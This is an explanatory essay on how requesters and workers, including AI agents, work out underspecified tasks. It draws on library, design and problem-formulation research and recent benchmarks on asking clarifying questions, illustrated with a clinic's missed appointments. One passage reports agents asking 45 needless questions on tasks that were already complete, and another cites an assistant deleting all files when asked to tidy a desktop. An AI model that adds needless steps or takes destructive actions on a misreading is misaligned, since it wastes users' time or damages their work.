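# Working out a task together, and whether AI can take part

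## What it means to work out a task together

Working out a task together means that the person who wants something done and the person or system that will do it settle what the work is. This happens between library users and librarians, customers and software developers, managers and staff, and now people and AI systems that can work for hours on one instruction. The opening instruction is usually short, but by the end the two sides need a specification, which is a shared description of the task that covers its goal, the context the worker needs, and the constraints on how the worker may do it.

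### One request and what it leaves open

Suppose a clinic manager asks a colleague, an outside analyst or an AI system for "something to cut missed appointments". The request leaves open at least four questions that the result depends on, even though it sounds clear enough to start on and a text-message reminder is the obvious thing to build.

One is the word "missed". In England, the NHS Data Dictionary's *Attended or Did Not Attend Code* has separate values for appointments that did not happen because the patient stayed away without warning, the patient arrived too late to be seen, the patient cancelled, or the clinic cancelled. In Wales, the NHS Wales Data Dictionary's *Non Attendee* definition includes patients who come to the clinic but leave without seeing the consultant. It also includes those who ring to cancel on the morning of the appointment, because they have to give warning before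 that day. A manager worried about idle doctors would want to count late cancellations whose slots the clinic cannot refill. One worried about untreated patients might also count the clinic's own cancellations, so the two could disagree about whether a project had succeeded.

*Which patients miss appointments with general practice and the reasons why* (Parsons, Bryce and Atherton, 2021), a review of 26 studies, found that people under 21, people in deprived areas and people with a mental health diagnosis are among those more likely to miss appointments. The manager may want a lower figure for the whole clinic or for one of these groups. A worker who tries to predict who will miss appointments will also be tempted to use mental health diagnoses, and the manager has not said which records the worker may open.

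It is also not settled that reminders are the answer. *Targeting the Use of Reminders and Notifications for Uptake by Populations (TURNUP)* (McLean, Gee and Booth, 2014) reports that simple reminders work across a wide range of settings. But in the studies it compared, forgetting accounted for only 8% to 45% of the patients who did not attend. Others gave transport, work, illness or the clinic's own scheduling errors as the reason. A reminder does little for someone who cannot get the morning off. Because reminders are a sensible guess, it is easy to build them without asking anybody.

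### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test tasks for AI systems, divides a specification into three parts. The goal is the intended final state, what the worker must hand over, and whatever has to be true for the work to count as finished. The context is the people and things involved, the inputs, and the facts about the setting that the worker needs to produce the result. The constraints are the permitted actions, the rules on access and approval, and anything that must not change.

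For the clinic, the definition of "missed" and the choice of patients are part of the goal, because they determine which number has to fall. The reasons this clinic's patients stay away and the way its booking system stores cancellations are context. The rule on records is a constraint.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw these lines differently in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from test tasks. They separate out a fourth kind, inputs, for the files, data sources and tools that a worker must find. They also count thresholds and filters as constraints, such as the undefined "top" in "List top customers". By that rule, the meaning of "missed" would be a constraint too. The label matters less than whether the worker looks for gaps of every kind, because someone who understands the goal perfectly can still open records that the clinic keeps closed. For this reason, Huang and colleagues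 score finishing a task separately from keeping to its constraints.

### Ambiguous and missing information

Information is ambiguous when it allows several reasonable readings, and missing when the person never gave it. In the clinic, "missed" is ambiguous, and a worker who stops over the word can list what it might mean. The rule on records is missing. Since nothing in the request is about records, the worker can find the question only by thinking ahead to what the job will need.

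Pu and colleagues separate the two by what the worker can still achieve. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a different answer that may be complete, while a request that lacks critical information can't be solved until the worker gets that information. The clinic example fits this only loosely, because a worker could build a whole prediction system before finding out which records are off limits.

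Papers also use the word "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information, as do Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. In *AM-Bench*, a request is underspecified if a detail that the result depends on is ambiguous or missing. This wider sense is more useful for someone who has to deal with both problems.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found a way to measure how much information is missing. They describe a problem as a set of variables, some known and some not, with logical rules connecting them and one target variable to find. The target is known when it has the same value in every combination of values still possible. Otherwise, they look for the smallest set of unknown variables that would determine the target, whatever their values turn out to be, and call the size of that set *k*. Suppose the manager has decided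 on text reminders and asks how many the clinic can pay for next month, but gives neither the budget nor the price of a message. The worker needs both figures, so *k* is 2, and a worker who asks only one question will have to guess. The measure needs a complete list of variables in advance. No such list exists for "something to cut missed appointments", and drawing it up is part of the job.

### Why people start with an incomplete description

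A manager can rarely write down everything a software project requires before work begins. Parnas and Clements (1986) explained why in *A Rational Design Process*. In most cases, the people who commission a system do not know exactly what they want, and they cannot tell the developers all that they know.

Some needs are tacit, meaning that the person does not state them because they seem obvious or are hard to put into words. The clinic manager may know that the reception desk cannot take more calls on a Monday morning and never think to mention it. People discover other needs only when they see a result. The manager may notice that a first list of missed appointments includes patients whose appointments the clinic had moved, and only then decide that those should not count.

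Some of the description also depends on facts that only the worker can learn, however careful the manager is on the first day. The booking system might store every cancellation under one code, whoever made it, in which case the manager's preferred definition can't be computed. Many of the phone numbers might be out of date. Parnas and Clements made the same point about design, writing that developers learn many of the details only as they build, and that some of what they learn forces them to backtrack.

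### What librarians knew about requests

Reference librarians face this problem daily. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed special librarians and information specialists about how they find out what someone wants to know when that person cannot describe it precisely. He set out four levels of need. The visceral need may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words. The conscious need is one the person can describe, but in an ambiguous and rambling way. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to suit what they expect the files to hold.

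People who do not know the librarian well tend to open with the compromised version of their need, often by naming a particular item, so they sound more certain than they are. In Taylor's examples, a request for a directory address developed into a search on molds, and a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. If the clinic manager had asked for "a text reminder system", that would have been a compromised need in Taylor's sense, because the manager would have guessed what the worker could supply and asked for that without describing the problem.

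Taylor described the librarian's skill as working back with the person from the compromised need to the formalized one, and possibly to the conscious one, before turning it into a search. Along the way the librarian learns five things: the subject, the person's purpose, the person's background, how the question relates to the way the files are organized, and what kind of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical. He wrote that people frequently cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. A manager who has no view on attendance codes can still explain that doctors are sitting idle on Thursday afternoons, which helps a great deal in choosing a code.

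The interviews support the point about purpose better than they support the four levels, which Taylor took from earlier writing, some of it his own. He acknowledged that no quantitative data on this kind of negotiation existed.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) took the argument further in *ASK for Information Retrieval*. They proposed that people go to an information system after recognizing an anomaly in what they know about a topic, an "anomalous state of knowledge". People generally cannot specify what would resolve the anomaly, because that is the knowledge they lack. Retrieval systems of the time returned the text that most closely matched the request, as if the request described the ideal document. Belkin and colleagues objected that a document sets out what its author knows, whereas a request comes from what the user does not know.

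So Belkin and colleagues designed a system that would start from the user's description of the problem, two or three paragraphs long. The system would return one abstract and explain why it had chosen it. In a short dialogue, the user and the system would then establish whether the method of choosing was right, whether the document suited the problem and whether the need had changed, and the cycle would begin again. The researchers expected the anomaly, and the user's view of the problem, to change with each exchange.

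Belkin and colleagues differ from Taylor here, though not completely. Working back from a compromised need suggests that a fuller need already exists behind the request, whereas in their view there may be no complete need to go back to. Taylor allowed for some of this when he wrote that even the visceral need changes as information comes in. The difference affects what the worker should do. Good questions will bring out a full picture that the manager has merely shortened. But if the manager has never decided whether late arrivals count, a question forces a decision on the spot, and a rough first count may help more.

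People who use AI for research also tend to include more information in their later queries than in their first. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI system that searches the literature and writes reports. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rephrased the query after seeing an answer, the final query included information missing from the first, most often a limit of scope such as a period or a population. Three people are a small sample, and the logs don't show whether the researchers had this information all along or discovered it by reading the answer.

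### Executing a specification and helping to build one

Someone who executes a specification starts from a complete description and is responsible for carrying it out correctly, while someone who helps build the specification is also responsible for the description. Taylor similarly distinguished a command, which is a request for a specific item that the person assumes will meet the need, from a question, which is open-ended and negotiable.

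The two jobs go wrong in different ways. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes the risk that an assistant misunderstands the task from the risk that it understands the task but makes errors in carrying it out. Its example of misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop", even though it may have carried out each deletion correctly.

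Many people expect an AI system only to carry out instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write up a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. For the colleague, they described aims and open questions, and trusted that person to infer what they left unsaid and help define the work. For the AI, they wrote step-by-step instructions with compulsory check-ins, because they expected it to follow instructions literally. Yet they wanted an AI collaborator that would examine the goals, point out ambiguities and push back on an unclear request before starting. Nobody ran the instructions, so the study is evidence of what people expect of AI, not of what it can do.

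An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as search, files and code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context and instructions and runs its tools.

*RealCLI* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that work through typed commands, has a version of each job. In one mode, the agent receives the complete specification at the start. In the other, it receives an initial request and learns the rest by talking with a scripted user, whom it can ask for clarification or permission. Both modes use the same check of whether the agent reached the right final state. Even in the conversational mode, the agent's task is to recover a complete specification that existed before the conversation began, whereas the clinic manager has no such specification.

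### What taking part requires

A worker who helps build a specification has seven things to do. They rarely come in a fixed order, and a late discovery can reopen any of them.

1. Question the problem. If patients cannot get through on the phone to cancel, the clinic may need a better way to cancel more than it needs reminders.
2. Notice the gaps, both the word with several readings and the rule that nobody mentioned.
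3. Choose whether to ask. The worker can put a clarifying question to the manager, look the answer up, or make a stated assumption, which means choosing a reading and announcing it. There is also silent commitment: acting on one reading without saying that there were others. The manager then learns of the choice from the finished work, if at all.
4. Ask well. "What are your requirements?" hands the whole job back to the manager. "Do you count patients who arrive too late for us to see them?" is easy to answer, and the answer changes the count.
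5. Check understanding, since manager and worker can both talk about "no-shows" for weeks while counting different patients.
6. Revise. A first count might show that most of the empty slots come from the clinic's own rescheduling, and the task is then a different one.
7. Record what the two of them have settled and what is still open. Parnas and Clements gave the drafting to the developers and the review to the users, because users are rarely equipped to write such a document themselves.

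## Settling which problem to solve

A worker who builds a reminder system for the clinic has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the clinic's problem is a lack of reminders. If the doctors are idle for some other reason, they will stay idle even if the system works perfectly. *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2008), a draft of the theory they published in 2013, cites a study by Lyles of 33 cases in large American companies. In that study, 75% of the problems that went through problem-solving had to go back to deciding what the problem was.

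### Problems that arrive without a statement

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what a problem needs to count as well structured. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to describe the starting point, the goal, every state in between and the moves between them. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the solver must be able to predict each action's effects with complete accuracy. All of this must require only a practicable amount of search and computation. Simon treated these conditions as matters of degree, because what is practicable depends on the solver.

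A request for "something to cut missed appointments" is poorly defined in three ways. Nobody can test whether a solution works until somebody decides what counts as "missed". Nobody can list all the possible solutions, which might include a new phone line, different opening hours or a change to the booking rules. And nobody knows how this clinic's patients will respond to a text message.

Few problems are well structured throughout. Even in chess, Simon argued, a single move may be well structured but a whole game is not, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He concluded that problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. He did not go so far as to say that this preparation is all the real work. If it were, someone given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult.

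Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives the architect a number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a more realistic figure. Even after more conversation, the goals are still quite incomplete. So the architect divides the house into parts, and working on each part brings further requirements to mind. When thinking about the heating, for example, the architect has to ask how cold the winters get and how much heat the walls lose. At any moment the architect is working on a small, well-structured problem, although designing the house as a whole remains an ill-structured one.

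When people work this way, a decision about one part can undo an earlier decision about another without anybody noticing, and some requirements never come to mind. The order in which they consider the parts also affects the result. An architect who starts from the facade will design a different house from one who starts from the floor plan, and an analyst who starts with the wording of a text message will probably reach a different solution from one who starts with the empty slots.

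Simon wanted to show that AI programs needed no new kind of process for such problems. He proposed a problem solver that works on one small piece at a time, and a memory that interrupts it whenever a new requirement becomes relevant. A robot would also have to correct its picture of the world as it acted. For an agent at the clinic, that would mean revising the problem it is working on based on what it finds in the booking records.

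Rittel and Webber, also writing in 1973, were less hopeful about what they called wicked problems. They held that formulating such a problem is itself the problem. Baer and colleagues conclude from their work that nobody can count all the possible formulations of a complex problem, so a team can't know whether it has considered them all. It can only make sure that it has considered several before choosing one.

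### Why mixed teams settle too early

Baer and colleagues say that a group formulates a problem when it turns symptoms into alternative statements of what is wrong, each precise enough about causes for someone to look for solutions. They judge the result by its comprehensiveness, which is the number of alternative and relevant formulations the group finds. A formulation is relevant if it describes a mechanism that would produce at least one of the symptoms. It adds to the list if it explains a further symptom or gives another explanation of a symptom already covered.

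No single person knows enough to define a complex problem, which is the argument for a team with different backgrounds. But Baer and colleagues point to reviews that found little evidence that mixed groups outperform uniform ones. They argue that the differences that make such a team useful also make it narrow the problem too soon. They derive the obstacles the team faces from differences in what people know, how they understand it and what they want, combined with everyone's limited attention, memory and time.

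These differences in knowledge matter because groups mostly discuss what everybody already knows. A fact that others recognize is easy to communicate, and it seems more important once a second person confirms it. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), in which students read about candidates for student body president and then discussed them. Every member of a group had read some of the information, and only one member had read the rest. On average, the discussions covered 46% of the shared information and 18% of the unshared. At the clinic, everybody knows that patients forget, but perhaps only the receptionist knows how many callers give up before anyone answers.

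People also interpret the same facts through their own training. In a hospital system that Baer and colleagues describe, physicians took "high-quality care" to mean high-quality medical procedures, while a chaplain took it to include reverence and quality of life. In a consumer products company, marketing staff assumed that innovation would help revenue and the brand, but production staff assumed that it would raise costs by disrupting their processes. Assumptions like these often go unspoken, so even discovering that they differ takes time and effort.

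Differences in what people want lead to politics. Members with a lot at stake push hard, and members with little at stake give way because they would lose more by arguing than they could gain. People also hold back facts that would hurt their case. They jump to solutions too, which does the most damage to the formulation of the problem. Every solution implies a statement of the problem, so whoever proposes one early narrows what the group will consider. When a business school committee met to discuss its students' weak analytic skills, the accounting and finance members quickly proposed more accounting and finance courses. Other members replied with their own solutions, and the committee stopped looking for causes.

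People may also jump to a solution just to save effort, so even a single worker with no stake in the outcome may do it.

### Misunderstanding and conflict of interest

Baer and colleagues first derive the obstacles of knowledge and understanding while assuming that everybody wants the same thing, then add conflicting aims. This separates two kinds of disagreement that can look alike in a meeting.

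A representational gap is a difference in how team members define the problem. Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational Gaps, Information Processing, and Conflict in Functionally Diverse Teams*, argue that people from different functions perceive the team's task differently and come into conflict because they try to solve incompatible problems. *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity*, a later paper on the same idea, reports that incompatible definitions of the problem make a team worse at combining what its members know.

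Suppose a doctor and a nurse both want the clinic to do well, but the doctor thinks the problem is idle time and the nurse thinks it is untreated patients. Booking two patients into each slot would solve the doctor's problem but do nothing for patients who miss their appointments. The two may argue for an hour about double-booking before either realizes that they disagree about what the project is for.

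A conflict of interest would be different. If the head of IT wants a reminder system because it would bring a larger budget, explaining the nurse's view more clearly will not remove the disagreement, and might show the head of IT which facts to withhold. The two kinds of disagreement also make each other worse. Baer and colleagues warn that people who cannot understand one another begin to distrust one another, and then share even less.

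A representational gap can arise without rivalry, and even between people who aren't on a team. In *Conflict across representational gaps*, Cronin and Weingart (2019) apply the idea to scientific communication, where the sender and the receiver often have different knowledge. A manager and an outside analyst are in much the same position.

### Symptoms first, then causes

Managers could try to avoid these obstacles by choosing the right team members or by paying people to share what they know. Baer and colleagues reject both for most organizations. Managers seldom know in advance what each person knows and wants, and they cannot measure how hard somebody is trying to understand a colleague. So the researchers designed a procedure that a facilitator can run with the team that exists:

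1. The facilitator limits the discussion to symptoms, and rules out causes and solutions.
2. Each member silently writes down symptoms and the evidence for them. The members then take turns to read one out, and the group discusses each until none are left.
3. The group writes a single document that every member must accept.
4. People outside the group who have a stake in the matter review the document and add to it.

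The group then goes through the same four steps for causes, with solutions still off the table.

Each rule counters particular obstacles. Writing before talking records information that members haven't yet shared and makes it harder for one person to dominate. Discussing every item makes people explain their terms. Giving everyone a veto gives members a reason to understand each other's objections. Holding back solutions reduces political maneuvering, because people can't easily tell from a list of symptoms whose budget will grow.

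At the clinic, the symptoms might be that patients miss appointments without warning, arrive too late, or come on the wrong day, and that empty slots cluster on Thursday afternoons. The second round could then produce a list like this one.

| Candidate cause | Symptoms it could explain | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients forget and nobody reminds them | Absences without warning, some wrong-day arrivals | Ask a sample of patients why they did not come |
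| Patients cannot get through to cancel | Absences without warning | Count the calls that nobody answered |
| Patients cannot leave work or find transport | Absences, late arrivals, perhaps the Thursday pattern | Compare times of day and bus timetables |
| The clinic moves appointments and patients do not hear | Absences, wrong-day arrivals, perhaps the Thursday pattern | Look for changed times in the booking log |

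"No reminders" is now one of four possible causes, and it does not explain why Thursdays are worse. It may still matter most, but Baer and colleagues leave the choice between causes to the next stage, where the group tests them.

People may leave some causes off the list. Baer and colleagues cite Lyles and Mitroff (1980), who found that organizations often avoid defining problems in ways that reflect badly on past management decisions. The clinic's own rescheduling is one such cause, and it may be easier for an outsider to raise than for the person who draws up the rota.

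The same reasoning applies to instructions for an AI system. The professionals Petridis and colleagues studied wrote steps for the AI to follow, and a list of steps already contains a decision about what the problem is. A manager who wants help with that decision could describe the symptoms, ask for possible causes and the evidence that would tell them apart, and leave reminders out of the first request.

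The evidence for the whole procedure is weak. Baer and colleagues describe three organizations that used it. Senior managers at the consumer products company quickly adopted many of the recommendations. The business school's faculty unanimously approved a redesigned program after earlier attempts had ended in acrimony, and participants at the hospital system thought the outcome exceeded their objectives. The researchers say this is not scientific evidence. The cases show that people accepted the results, which has some value after years of quarrelling, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers give no figures on whether the original symptoms went away.

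### When a solution changes the problem

Research on designers complicates the rule against early solutions. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross studied nine experienced industrial designers, who each worked in a laboratory on a small assignment to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Their observations supported a model called co-evolution, in which designers develop the problem and the solution together. A designer tries an idea, learns something new about the problem from it, restates the problem and looks for ideas again, until the problem and solution fit.

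Teams also develop the problem and the solution together. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a study of team-based design practice, found that episodes of this co-evolution occurred regularly and moved in various directions between problem and solution. The team leader often started them, and they tended to accompany expressions of uncertainty.

On this view, a rough reminder system might be a good way to learn why patients miss appointments. If the clinic texts fifty patients and a dozen reply that they have been trying to cancel since Monday, the problem to solve now includes how patients cancel. The clinic might have taken much longer to find this out without the texts.

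But an early idea can also hold designers back. Ball and Christensen's (2019) review of research on how designers think, *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, found good evidence for both co-evolution, where an early solution changes how designers understand the problem, and fixation, where they stay too close to an idea they already have.

The difference probably depends on whether anyone has a reason to defend the idea. It is harder for a department head to drop a system proposed in front of colleagues than for a designer working alone to drop a sketch. Baer and colleagues designed their procedure for groups whose members have positions to defend. One manager and one analyst could reasonably try a cheap solution early, provided they agree beforehand what result would make them give it up.

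### How many formulations, and how much time

In *Opening the Black Box of Heterogeneous Value Creation*, Lundmark (2014) tested whether more formulations of a problem lead to better solutions. The analysis covered 284 business students, who played a turnaround specialist at a fictitious electronics retailer with falling sales. They received one, three or five formulations of the problem, such as competition from internet retailers or poor customer experience, each with three more specific versions. Only some students had a time limit. Three experts then scored each solution for novelty and economic value.

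Solutions from students with three formulations scored 12% higher on value than solutions from students with one. Solutions from students with five scored 9% lower on value than those from students with three. The number of formulations made no difference to novelty. The time limit lowered novelty by 11% and value by 8%. Lundmark expected the time limit to do the most harm to students with many formulations, but found no such interaction. The results therefore give no reason to consider fewer formulations when time is short.

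These effects are small, and the drop from three formulations to five was barely statistically significant. Students with more formulations also had more information about the company, which may explain part of the benefit. The experiment also does not test Baer and colleagues' procedure, because the students worked alone and received ready-made formulations. Their situation is closer to that of a manager who asks an AI system for a list of possible causes. If the result carries over, a manager would get more from a few clearly different causes than from one, and a very long list could be worse than a short one.

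Ostrowski's Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *Essays on Collective Creative Problem-Solving*, looked at teams that had to find the problem themselves. Twenty-eight researchers from four universities were preparing a proposal for a multi-million-dollar engineering research center. They met online in four teams for an hour to decide which problem the center should address. The teams answered similar questions in one of two orders. Two teams began with the current state ("What do we do first?") and worked towards the goal. The other two began with the desired state ("Where do we end up?") and worked back.

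Teams that began with the current state took fewer but longer turns than teams that began with the desired state (124 turns against 224, averaging 100 words against 52). They tended to examine one idea at a time, and 54% of their members said nothing in at least two of the discussion's four quarters, compared with 27% in the desired-state teams. The desired-state teams more often connected one field to another. They also asked more questions in total, although a smaller share of their turns contained one (about 16%, against 19% in the current-state teams).

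One current-state team ran out of time and produced no problem statement. The other team's statement covered six research areas, but the team had expertise in only four of them. The desired-state teams' statements covered five and four areas, and each team had an expert in every area its statement covered. Ostrowski had thought the drawback might be that these teams would drift from the original concern, because they spent less time evaluating ideas. He saw little sign of this, but the study did not measure how well a statement addressed that concern.

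With only two teams in each condition, the differences could easily come from the people in them. The study's main measure of success also suits a grant proposal better than a clinic. Researchers choosing what to work on should pick a problem they are equipped to solve, but a worker asked for help should be more suspicious of a good fit. Ostrowski illustrates the danger with engineers who learn that the women of a remote village walk miles for water. The engineers would naturally plan a well, but the women value the walk because they may not leave home for any other reason. A software developer who looks at missed appointments and sees a need for software could be making the same mistake.

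## Deciding whether to ask, look it up or assume

Suppose the manager and the analyst agree to start by counting missed appointments. The analyst still has to decide what "missed" means. They can ask the manager, check what last year's attendance report counted, state an assumption and carry on, or choose a definition without telling the manager.

Making an assumption without saying so takes no effort at the time, but it can cause problems later. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models handle everyday tasks, gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport. The traveller might book a place to stay from an AI system's plan, and only then discover that the plan depends on having a car.

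### When a question is worth its cost

A worker should ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong × chance of a usable answer > cost of the question.

When a worker goes ahead on a best guess, the expected loss is the chance that the guess is wrong times the loss if it is. Asking removes that expected loss only if the answer is usable, so the left side is the loss that asking prevents on average.

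This example applies the rule to the clinic, using invented numbers. The analyst gives the likelier reading of "missed" a probability of 0.7. A wrong guess leads to 60 minutes of rework. A question takes 3 minutes, and the manager can always answer it. A stated assumption takes the manager half a minute to read. If it is wrong, the manager notices half the time, and the fix then takes 5 minutes. If the manager doesn't notice, the rework takes the full 60 minutes.

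| Option | Average cost if 70% sure | Average cost if 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a reading silently | 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes |
| State the assumption | 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60) = 10.25 minutes | 0.5 + 0.02 × 32.5 = 1.15 minutes |
| Ask | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

At 70% confidence, the analyst should clearly ask. At 98%, stating the assumption is narrowly the best option. With these figures, asking is best when the chance of being wrong is above about 8%, and staying silent is best when it is below about 2%. The simple rule would put the threshold for asking at 5%, because it compares asking only with guessing silently.

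The result also depends on how often the manager notices a wrong assumption. Even at 70%, stating the assumption would take only 2 minutes on average if the manager always noticed. But it would take less time than asking a question only if the manager noticed more than about 94% of wrong assumptions.

People probably don't often notice an agent's wrong assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether an agent's answers were correct. In one test, those who saw a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions recognized about 65% of the wrong answers. In a later test with 12 people, an interface that displayed both barely changed the overall accuracy of their judgments (77%, against 73% without it) and made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Not all the agent's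 errors were wrong assumptions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a manager would catch one.

A note about an assumption is also a weak sign that something is wrong. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) examines agents that turn engineering briefs into specifications. The agents noted an assumption in five of six misreadings, but also in 19 of 41 correct specifications. Letting them ask questions corrected all six misreadings, but they also asked 45 questions on tasks that were already complete.

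Decision theorists call the benefit of asking a question its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Value of Information* to decide when an AI system should ask. Their system simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden on the user. They object to the common alternative, asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, because it ignores what is at stake. Being 95% sure may be enough for drawing a chart but not for deleting records. In tests that ranged from guessing animals to medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

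An assistant deciding whether to ask can also take into account that people may correct it without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares asking now with acting now and hearing afterwards what was wrong. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it asked less and relied on the corrections. This makes sense when a correction takes one message, but less sense when it arrives after an hour's work.

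### What shifts the answer

Some actions cannot be undone. For example, the analyst can't unsend texts to patients who "missed" an appointment if the list turns out to include people whose appointments the clinic had moved. Suppose the apologies would take 600 minutes. Even if the analyst is 98% certain, guessing silently would now lose 12 minutes on average, while asking would still take only 3. Stating the assumption while sending the messages doesn't help, because the manager reads it too late. The analyst has to state it and wait for a reply, which amounts to asking.

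The manager may also have no answer. If the analyst has to fall back on a stated assumption whenever the reply is unusable, then with the invented numbers, asking first is worthwhile only when the chance of a usable answer is above about 29%. People often lack an answer because they have not thought about the matter yet. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often did not specify a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they did not want.

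The analyst can find other answers in the files. The manager probably does not know how the booking system codes cancellations, and the analyst can check in a minute. Looking first can also show that a question is unnecessary. If the log contains only two late arrivals in a year, it hardly matters whether they count. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) formally states the general point that a question has no positive information value if the answer would change neither what the worker believes nor what the worker should do. But the files can only show what the clinic counted before, and the manager may want something different this time.

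When there are several gaps, asking about them together saves interruptions. If the manager loses 2 of the 3 minutes to the interruption and spends 1 answering, four questions take 12 minutes separately and 6 together. Some answers are also of little use alone. Knowing the budget for text messages doesn't help without knowing the price of a message, so a worker who values each question separately might conclude that neither is worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limitation, because it evaluates only one question ahead.

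The drawback of bundling questions is that people may answer only some of them. Pu and colleagues used an AI judge to look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common fault was combining several questions into one.

### What people do

People roughly follow the rule in imagined situations. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants tended to list all the drinks if there were only a few, but more often asked what the customer wanted if there were many and the customer's taste was unknown.

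In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask or act when an instruction was unclear. The possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. A more serious possible mistake raised it by only about 4 points.

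People doing an actual task ask less than this might suggest. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a collaborative building game set in a Minecraft-like world. An "architect" who can see the target structure but cannot touch the blocks tells a "builder" where to place them. Experts had marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing. Sixteen referred to something in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks, and the builders did not ask about any of them. Among the other 24, the researchers found only one that was close to the subject of a later question.

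Many of these phrases did no harm. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" is. Other phrases led to rework. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder guessed and then had to revise extensively. The study did not measure whether asking would have saved time overall.

Builders were generally willing to ask questions. The same dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation. Builders asked "what color blocks?" when the architect had not given a color, and how to orient two blocks when the architect had given only their color and number. Perhaps missing information is easier to notice than ambiguity because the builder cannot place a block without choosing a color, whereas an ambiguous phrase already seems to have a meaning.

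They also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?" This is sensible in the game because the architect sees each block as it lands and a mistake takes seconds to fix. It is much riskier for an analyst to work alone for a week before asking, because a mistake could take far longer to fix.

Madge and colleagues also gave language models the builder's role and told them to ask if anything was unclear. The best model, which is now old, asked five relevant questions about the 16 ambiguities on which people had guessed without asking.

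### What asking recovers on long tasks

Pu and colleagues removed information from complete tasks to find out how much asking a question helps an agent. Their method, LHAW, draws on three existing collections of tasks, which cover office work at a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany), code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and jobs that use many different software tools (MCP-Atlas). They chose tasks on which leading models could succeed or at least make good progress, so that later failures would be due to the missing information.

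A language model first marks the pieces of information in each task. For each one, it estimates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily the agent could work out the right one. The pieces that matter most and are hardest to work out become the main candidates for removal.

The model can then delete a piece, make it vague or replace it with a generic phrase. For example, one task is to make spreadsheet headers sky blue, and it includes the exact color code. Deleting the color leaves an instruction to change the background color. Making it vague gives "a specific shade of blue", and replacing it with a generic phrase gives "an appropriate color".

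Finally, agents attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed. They discard versions in which the removal merely created a different, valid task. The published set has 285 altered tasks, all made by deletion.

Vague wording hurt performance more than deletions did. In a separate test on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the vague versions and 29.6% of the versions with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" invites a confident wrong guess, while a deletion may leave a gap that the agent can notice. The builders' behavior fits this explanation.

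The researchers then let agents question a simulated user who knew the complete task. An agent passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks, all of which it could pass with complete instructions.

| Type of gap | Tasks | Passed without asking | Passed with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% |
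| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| All | 100 | 47% | 78% |

Most of the gain came from asking about the missing information that mattered most, as the rule predicts. Being able to ask raised the average success rate across all the models tested from 44% to 73% on MCP-Atlas, but only from 30% to 37% on the office tasks and from 73% to 79% on code repair.

These figures show what asking can achieve under favorable conditions. Pu and colleagues told the agents that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so the results do not show how often models ask unprompted. The simulated user was also always available. The models date from late 2025.

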